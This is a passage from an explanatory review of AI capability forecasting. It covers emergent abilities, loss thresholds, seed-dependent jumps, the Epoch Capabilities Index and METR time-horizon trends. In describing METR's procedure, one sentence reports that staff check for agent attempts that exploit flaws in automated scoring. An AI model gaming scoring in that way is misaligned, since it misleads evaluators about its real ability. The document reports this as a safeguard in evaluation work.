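The Brier score can even improve when ability does not. Suppose a model always gives the first of four options a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the options, its average Brier score is 1.02, where lower is better. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither model's probabilities depend on the question, so the score can improve smoothly from 1.02 to 0.75 without any gain in ability.

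Sun and Wang (2025), as summarized by Berti and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion from public results for thousands of models. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp jump in performance as model size increased. But the models came from many developers and were trained differently. If each model family improved suddenly at a different size, the combined curve would still look gradual.

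### Thresholds in loss

Wei and colleagues mostly plotted abilities against compute. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted them against loss. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested them repeatedly during training on twelve English and Chinese benchmarks. All the models used the same text mixture, tokenizer and architecture, so their losses were comparable.

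Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The team also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all stayed close to chance on these four.

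For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues checked whether the scoring rule was responsible for the sudden improvement. The probability that models gave to the correct answer also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score started improving earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving all four options equal probability.

The multiple-choice format probably doesn't explain the threshold either, because RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains the difference, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge from school and professional subjects.

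A threshold in loss explains why a smaller model can have an ability that a larger one lacks. For example, the 13-billion-parameter model in Meta's first LLaMA release beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU despite using less compute. It was trained on more text, which was also better filtered.

The finding has limited use for forecasting, because researchers identified the threshold only after models had crossed it, and the value of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this tokenizer. Berti and colleagues also describe work by Elhady and others in which two models with matching loss on text had very different abilities.

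An experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), also described in the survey, points to one cause of thresholds. The researchers mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share, the model memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share, or a critical model size, it began to learn them. This happens because a model with limited capacity lowers its loss most by learning common patterns first. The change was just as abrupt when the researchers measured loss, so it didn't depend on a pass-or-fail score.

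### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that smooth scaling laws are made of jumps. In their theory, a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. A model learns the most frequently used skills first, and the frequency of use follows a power law. If the $k$th skill is needed with probability $p_k$, then a model that has learned the first $n$ skills has a remaining avoidable loss of

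$$L - L_{\infty} \propto \sum_{k>n} p_k, \qquad p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad L - L_{\infty} \propto n^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $L_{\infty}$ is the irreducible loss, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly skills become rarer. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times as large can learn ten times as many skills, and loss follows a power law in model size.

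Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to show that this can happen. It had 500 subtasks. In each, a network had to tell whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks were common and others rare, with $\alpha$ set to 0.4. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. At that value of $\alpha$, ten times as many parameters should in theory cut the avoidable loss by 60 percent.

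The results were less clear when Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of real text. For some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several. They suggest that predicting most tokens takes more than one skill. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because it can then explain an abrupt curve as one skill and a gradual curve as several.

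Later research has supported parts of the theory. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law in skill frequencies from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with more parameters but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with more training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to repeated text. Repeating text adds no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text it is trained on.

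Many apparent jumps might also come from a single skill, using examples in the input. Berti and colleagues report that Lu and others tested four families of models on 22 tasks without examples and found emergent abilities on only two of the tasks. Later models do well on hard tests without examples, so the result may apply mainly to models of that period.

Drawing on the study of complex systems, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a curve of test scores, whether smooth or abrupt, isn't enough to determine whether an ability is emergent. Researchers would have to find a simpler mechanism inside the model that explains the behavior without reference to the individual parameters.

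### Chance in training

Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't tell how much its abilities depend on luck. The random seed, a number chosen before training, determines the model's initial parameters and the order of its training text. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small networks of each size on addition, changing only the seed. The networks were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results split into two groups, one that largely failed and one that did well. The share of successful runs rose gradually with network size.

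An invented example shows how this can produce a jump. Suppose a training run either fails and scores zero or succeeds and scores 90 percent, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10, 30, 70 and 95 percent. The average score rises steadily, from 9 to 27, 63 and 86 percent. But a researcher who trains one model of each size is most likely to see two failures followed by two successes, which looks like an ability that appears suddenly at the third size. In about one in five such sets of four runs, a larger model will score lower than a smaller one.

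Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in language models. They replaced the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, with random numbers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. Some copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format, while others scored 25 percent or more. A model three times as large consistently scored about 25 percent or better. The two groups remained when they measured loss, so the scoring rule hadn't created them. But the split mainly concerned whether a model learned the format, and it is weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

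Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause. They used ten training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied between runs. The probability the model gave to the correct number stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model.

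The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that controls how much each earlier token affects a prediction. Before the jump, the model spread its attention almost evenly over the sequence. Afterwards, one part of the model concentrated on the preceding token and another on the token to be copied. When the researchers inserted the later attention patterns into the earlier copy of the model, that copy gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that learning these patterns caused the jump, and Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell want to see this kind of mechanism. So far, the evidence covers only simple behaviors in small models.

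Training hundreds of frontier models to measure how much results vary by luck would be far too expensive. Forecasters therefore don't know how closely the results of one large run would match those of others the same size.

### Scores that fall and then recover

On some tests, larger models do worse for a while. On Hindsight Neglect, a test of judging bets, OpenAI's smaller models declined in this way, and GPT-4 reversed the decline. A bet with a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $50 is a bad decision even if the person who takes it wins, because it loses $85 on average. But in the worked examples before the question, good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model could answer them all by looking only at the outcome. A plausible explanation is that the weakest models guess, somewhat better ones pick up this misleading shortcut, and the best ones work out the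 odds.

TruthfulQA may be a similar case. Wei and colleagues report that larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common human misconceptions, while the largest version of Gopher later did much better than chance. But the Gopher result came from a multiple-choice version of the test, so the two trends aren't directly comparable.

Luck can also make average accuracy fall as models get larger. In one of the artificial tasks that Zhao and colleagues studied, the average fell over a range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. A forecaster who saw only the average would conclude that larger models were worse at the task, when they were only less likely to learn it.

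### Predicting a jump by finetuning

Snell and colleagues try to predict when an ability will appear using only models that don't yet have it. They start from the observation that finetuning, or further training on examples of a task, brings out the ability in weaker models. More examples bring it out in models that are weaker still. The method has four steps:

1. Save copies of a model at many points in its pretraining, while it still scores at chance.
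2. Finetune each copy on different amounts of data from the task.
3. For each amount of data, estimate the loss at which scores start to rise.
4. Fit a curve to these thresholds and extend it down to the few examples that a prompt would contain.

The curve has the form

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{a} + C,$$

where $E$ is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears, $D$ is the number of finetuning examples, and $k$, $a$ and $C$ are fitted constants. The last step gives the loss that a model will need to do the task without finetuning.

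The team tested this on the open OpenLLaMA models. They fitted the curve to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true threshold. They then removed the strongest copies from the fit to test how far ahead the method could predict. The last column of the table gives the result in time, assuming that training compute grows fivefold a year.

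| Benchmark | How far ahead, in compute | Months of warning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 11 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 10 |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times | 6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 5 |

This is much less than the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4, but Snell and colleagues were predicting when a flat line would start to rise. One of their GSM8K forecasts narrowly missed the target, even though an earlier one made with weaker models had succeeded.

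An error of 0.1 in loss can also be large at the frontier. By DeepMind's formula, training with 100 times Chinchilla's compute would lower loss by about that much.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they couldn't check. Llama 2 models solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test, and the 70-billion-parameter version solved 0.16 percent. After finetuning all three sizes, the team predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 lower than the largest model's. They estimated that this would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 3 model falls within that range, but Meta trained it on different data, so its result can't be used to test the forecast.

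Converting loss to model size relies on a separate scaling law for Llama 2. Under DeepMind's formula, enlarging a 70-billion-parameter model without limit, while keeping the amount of training text the same, would lower its loss by at most 0.08. The two training recipes differ, but the contrast shows that a predicted size can depend strongly on the choice of law.

The method also needs examples of the ability in question. Snell and colleagues don't know why finetuning shifts the threshold, and they expect the method may work less well for AI agents, whose tasks can require many different skills at once.

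## Extending capability trends across successive models

The finetuning method needs saved copies of a model, and most of the other methods described so far need its loss. Outsiders have neither for frontier models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They do have test scores and release dates, so many forecasters look for a trend in ability across released models instead. Such a trend includes the gains from reinforcement learning, but it doesn't separate the causes of progress.

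### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, derived a scaling law without training any models. They collected the scores of about 100 public models on standard benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a few numbers per model capture most of the differences. Within a family of models that share a training recipe, each of these numbers rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. With a single number for ability, the law is

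$$\text{ability} = a_f + b_f \log C, \qquad \text{score on a harder test} = \sigma(w \times \text{ability} + c),$$

where $C$ is training compute, $a_f$ and $b_f$ are constants for family $f$, and $w$ and $c$ are constants for the harder test. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from zero to one.

Model families differ in how much ability they get from a given amount of compute, but they all share the second equation, so forecasters can combine families whose scores would look badly scattered when plotted against compute. Ruan and colleagues found that several abilities described as emergent followed smooth S-shaped curves that could be predicted from weaker models. They also used GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how well it would carry out tasks as an agent, taking many actions in a row.

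That second forecast requires a finished model's scores on the simpler tests. For a model that hasn't been trained yet, a forecaster has to start from its planned compute and assume that it will belong to a known family, because nobody knows $a_f$ and $b_f$ for a new recipe until someone has trained a few models with it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark is informative for only a short time. The first two GPT models would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, while recent models all get nearly full marks on older tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one long scale. Epoch AI publishes an updated, rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

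The data consist of 1,324 average scores from 179 models. The team left out release dates and compute, as well as any model with results on three or fewer of the benchmarks. They then fitted

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(s_b\,(A_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $A_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $s_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

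A high score may come from a strong model or an easy test. The formula can separate the two because many models have taken several of the same tests. In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 1:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 50% |

If the easy test's difficulty is set at zero, a score of 73 percent puts Model A at 1, and 88 percent puts Model B at 2. Model B gets 27 percent on the hard test, which puts that test one unit above it, at 3. Model C scores 50 percent on the hard test, so it is also at 3, two units above Model A, although the two models never took the same test. The real calculation estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once by minimizing the squared errors in the predicted scores. Only differences on the scale matter, so the team fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande,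 at a difficulty of zero and a slope of 1.

On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ability of the best available model rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending this trend for three years gives an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which is roughly three times as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above GPT-4.5.

Ho and colleagues call this forecast naive. When they allowed the trend line to change slope once, the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. Extending the trend from GPT-5 would give 3.7 units in 2028 at the slower rate and 4.7 at the faster one. The acceleration is uncertain too, because the same procedure detected one in 38 percent of simulated histories that contained none.

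A single number also hides differences between companies. Claude models, for example, did better than their estimated ability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Ho and colleagues think the fit also overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve.

### How METR measures a time horizon

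An index value of 4.4 doesn't tell anyone what a model could do. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to understand, which is how long a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity while METR times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary mean.
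2. An AI agent attempts each task several times. Software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and staff check for attempts that exploited a flaw in the scoring.
3. For each AI model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50 percent.
5. METR plots the horizons against release dates, with the horizons on a logarithmic axis, and draws a straight line through the models that were the best when they came out.

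Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works by itself for two hours. The people in the comparison are new to each task, so "two hours" is closer to what a new employee or freelancer would need than to what someone familiar with the code would.

The curve in step 3 is another logistic one. If $t$ is the length of the task and $h$ is the 50 percent horizon, then

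$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}, \qquad \text{80 percent horizon} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each model and gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones. Suppose that $h$ is 320 minutes and, to invent a value, $\beta$ is 0.6. Every tenfold increase in length then divides the odds of success by about four:

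| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 32 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 320 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 53 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The 80 percent horizon in this example is 32 minutes, a tenth of the 50 percent horizon. The shorter figure is more relevant to someone who needs reliable work.

Real tasks of similar length vary more in difficulty than the curve suggests. GPT-5 had a 50 percent time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50 percent success rate therefore comes mostly from differences between tasks and only partly from luck on each attempt.

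The two horizons aren't independent measurements either. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) explains that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the data separately. An AI model that improves on very long tasks can get a lower 80 percent horizon, because a shallower curve fits its results best.

### The doubling time

METR's first results, in March 2025, showed that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) updated these results, expanding the task set from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. When METR remeasured 14 models, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell to under four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, reached 320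 minutes, with a 95 percent interval of 170 to 729.

The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts and which tasks are used. With the new tasks, it was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. With the old tasks, the last two figures were 165 and 109 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which raised the estimates for recent models and lowered those for older ones.

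In November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and others that require judgment. Models did less well on the judgment tasks. Faisal (2026), relying on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time was now about 3.6 months (110 days) and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

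### One year on from Claude Opus 4.5

If a horizon $h_0$ doubles every $T$ days, then after $d$ days it is $h_0 \times 2^{d/T}$. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, a doubling time of 131 days gives 2.79 doublings in a year, which multiplies the horizon by 6.9, to about 37 hours. The table repeats the calculation for all three doubling times and for both ends of METR's interval for Opus 4.5.

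| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | From 170 minutes | From 320 minutes | From 729 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 10 hours | 19 hours | 44 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 20 hours | 37 hours | 84 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 49 hours | 92 hours | 208 hours |

The figures in the middle column range from about half a working week to more than two working weeks, and all of them come from METR's data. After one year, the choice of starting year matters about as much as the uncertainty in the starting horizon. After two years, the same three trends would give 71, 254 and 1,571 hours. The choice of starting year then matters far more, because error in the doubling time compounds and error in the starting horizon doesn't.

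Errors in the level of the horizons have less effect on forecast dates. If every horizon were ten times too long, the true trend would be 3.3 doublings behind the published one, or about 14 months at 131 days per doubling. One of the main attractions of an exponential trend is that even a large error in measuring the tasks only delays the forecast, provided the error is the same factor for short and long tasks.

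The 320-minute figure needs a small correction because METR fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure on March 3, 2026. The mistake had made every curve slightly too shallow, and fixing it lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. A full 20 percent cut would lower the central estimates to about 16, 29 and 73 hours.

### How far to trust the minutes

Data on human completion times are weakest for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compared estimates with measured times where both existed, and concluded that about 80 percent of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. A task can rank among the longest because someone overestimated its length, so the top end of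 the list contains more overestimates than underestimates. This tends to make the best models look better than they are. One rough correction lowers their horizons by about 30 percent, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows how uncertain horizon estimates become when a model nears the limit of the test. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and says the estimate shouldn't be taken literally. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is extrapolation. A few tasks can also change the estimate substantially. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, the horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because those included a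 few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

Better results on short tasks can also lower a model's estimated 50 percent horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had actually failed, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and without them a steeper curve fitted best.

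From May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks. All three central projections for the year after Opus 4.5 exceeded that limit. METR therefore needed new, longer tasks to check a forecast made with the old ones, and changing the tasks had already moved the trend once.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question the assumption behind METR's curve that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Instead of relying on this assumption, they estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the time tasks take humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Extending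 the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

Their curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's method did, on all twelve measures they tried. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the estimate for Opus 4.5 hardly depends on which one is used. The choice affects the trend more, because a line that starts in 2023 begins with GPT-4 in the flat stretch, where horizons could lengthen with little gain in ability.

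Nguyen and Fithian then plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of growing ability on these tasks, even if labeling its vertical axis in units of time is questionable. The label matters more for forecasts, because a forecast of 92 hours is useful only if people know what a 92-hour task demands, and the relation between time and difficulty could be flat or steep beyond the longest task measured so far.

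Human times were missing or invalid for 29 percent of the tasks, but this seems to affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, while the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. The check couldn't cover the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. That would make the recorded times too short for those tasks in particular, which could change the doubling time as well.

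### Which curve to extend

METR's first paper found that exponential growth fitted the time horizons much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Later data are less clear. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the results of Time Horizon 1.1. All four fitted those results equally well but gave very different forecasts.

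In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested eight curves in a way closer to real forecasting. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its errors on later models, and repeated this as more data came in. On METR's horizons, the Epoch index and a mathematics index, a single straight line did poorly. The best fit was one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a shallower one for other models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. A fourth index, from a programming test that allows few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

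This evidence makes the 196-day doubling time hard to defend for a forecast one year ahead, because that figure averages in a period of slower progress. The evidence isn't enough to choose between 131 and 89 days. The 89-day figure better reflects recent practice but is based on only about two years of models.

Whether progress counts as exponential also depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of METR's horizon rises roughly in a straight line with their ability score, with an R² of 0.85:

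$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69A - 4.58}.$$

For GPT-5, this gives a time horizon of 181 minutes, between METR's older and newer estimates. The same progress is steady when measured on the index, at 0.55 units a year, but exponential when measured in minutes, with the horizon doubling about every four months. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. If so, the shape of a curve can't by itself show whether AI is improving faster than before. Forecasters can still use a trend to predict when a model will reach a particular score or horizon, because that doesn't require equal units.

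The conversion becomes shaky when Ho and colleagues extend it beyond the models it is based on, which had horizons of a few hours at most. They convert their forecast for October 2028 into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks counted around the clock or 48 forty-hour working weeks.

### Why a trend in time is not a law in compute

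Scaling laws for loss came from controlled experiments, but nobody ran one for time horizons. METR fits each model's curve without using the model's release date, and Nguyen and Fithian stress that the exponential growth is a purely empirical pattern in the results. To predict what would happen if compute grew more slowly, a forecaster has to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods.

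Ho and colleagues' index allows a rough estimate of each. They assume that ability depends on compute $C$ as

$$A = k \ln C + q,$$

where $q$ stands for the quality of the methods. They estimated $k$ from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Everything that compute didn't explain in the frontier models counted as better methods, which contributed about 0.30 units a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it adds $0.168 \times \ln 5$, or 0.27 units. The total of 0.57 is close to the observed trend, as it should be, since the method splits that trend into two parts.

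The split is very uncertain because the three families gave different values of $k$. The table uses the conversion formula to show how this uncertainty affects the time horizon's doubling time, assuming that methods keep improving at the same rate.

| Growth in training compute | Llama 2 ($k = 0.20$) | Average ($k = 0.168$) | Llama 3.1 ($k = 0.12$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 3.9 months | 4.0 months | 3.8 months |
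| 2.5-fold a year | 5.1 months | 5.0 months | 4.4 months |
| None | 8.7 months | 7.6 months | 5.6 months |

When compute grows at its past rate, all three estimates give nearly the same doubling time, so the trend provides almost no information about which is right. The estimates diverge only when compute growth changes. If compute stopped growing, reaching a horizon 16 times as long would take just under two years on one estimate and almost three on another.

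## Whether benchmark trends carry over to real work

A forecaster could predict next year's time horizon exactly and still be wrong about how useful the models will be. METR's trend measures performance on METR's own tasks, and most work differs from those tasks in ways that make it harder for AI. Expressing the results in working time doesn't make the tasks more like real work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, acknowledges the problem at the start, saying that the real-world meaning of benchmark results "remains unclear".

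### What a test leaves out

A manager might ask an employee to find out why the company's website has become slow and fix it. A benchmark version of this task would come with a copy of the code, a target speed and a program that checks whether the site meets it. At work, the employee would also have to know which parts of the site colleagues are about to replace, and decide how much risk of breaking something is acceptable. It might take weeks to learn whether the fix had helped.

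METR makes its tasks self-contained and clearly specified so that they are fair to both people and AI agents, and describes them as much "cleaner" than real work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original set. Their performance also dropped substantially when METR judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, which can pass a program that is too badly organized to maintain.

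Reinforcement learning probably widens the gap between benchmark performance and real work, because the tasks that are easiest to train on are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. A computer can score code faster than anyone can score the choice of a research direction. Epoch AI warned that the acceleration it measured came mostly from programming and mathematics, and that progress on abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up.

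Time horizons can also understate what agents can do. Cotra cites agents that, by February 2026, had written a web browser or a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than a simple reading of the agents' horizons suggested. These jobs were unusually well specified. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so no single horizon can describe them all.

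### Tests of judgment

The judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting.

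However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The bar must therefore be below the level at which a model would actually be useful to METR. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, so the best models are at most close to it there.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a test of this kind in September to evaluate Opus 5.5. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) introduced that test in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* to measure reasoning about questions that have no answer key. They collected 951 critiques of short philosophical and political arguments, and experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as correctness, clarity and strength.

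One argument in the dataset tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because a report of someone's belief is factual even if the belief is moral. The three experts rated the critique's strength between 0 and 0.1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The experts gave full marks for strength to a different critique, which is that calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true already endorses her moral views.

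Cooper and colleagues' ranking score uses pairs of critiques of the same argument. A model that puts a pair in the wrong order gets a penalty equal to the difference between the experts' overall ratings of the two critiques. The penalty for reversing the two critiques above is nearly 1, while the penalty for reversing two critiques rated 0.30 and 0.35 is only 0.05.

More capable models generally did better on the dataset, but letting a model reason before answering usually didn't help. This suggests that general ability carries over to judging arguments, while the kind of reasoning that has helped so much in mathematics carries over less. The evidence is limited because the experiments used models from 2025 and one person rated nearly all the critiques. Models could also take a shortcut, since the long critiques the researchers wrote were almost always strong and AI-written critiques were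 disproportionately weak.

METR saw a similar contrast in research work. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR (2026) later judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can check quickly.

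In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. METR's results clearly support the existence of a gap. It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because performance on verifiable tasks is measured as a time horizon in hours, while judgment is measured only against a rough bar that models are approaching. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, which leaves forecasters with little to extrapolate.

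### What OpenAI and Google measured

AI companies can observe how agents do on work that employees actually need done. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave success rates for research tasks that its staff had delegated to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports these figures for tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

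| Time the task would take a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

METR's formula can turn these rates into rough time horizons. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups gives:

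| | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 133 minutes | 16 minutes |

At these rates, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80 percent horizon would take about a year and a half to double. Agents improved most on longer tasks, which made the curve of success rate against task length shallower. The 80 percent figures are particularly uncertain because they come from extending a curve through two points to much shorter tasks.

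Two months earlier, in a post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI had announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a required success rate, so a system that succeeds on 35 percent of tasks of four to eight hours could still meet it.

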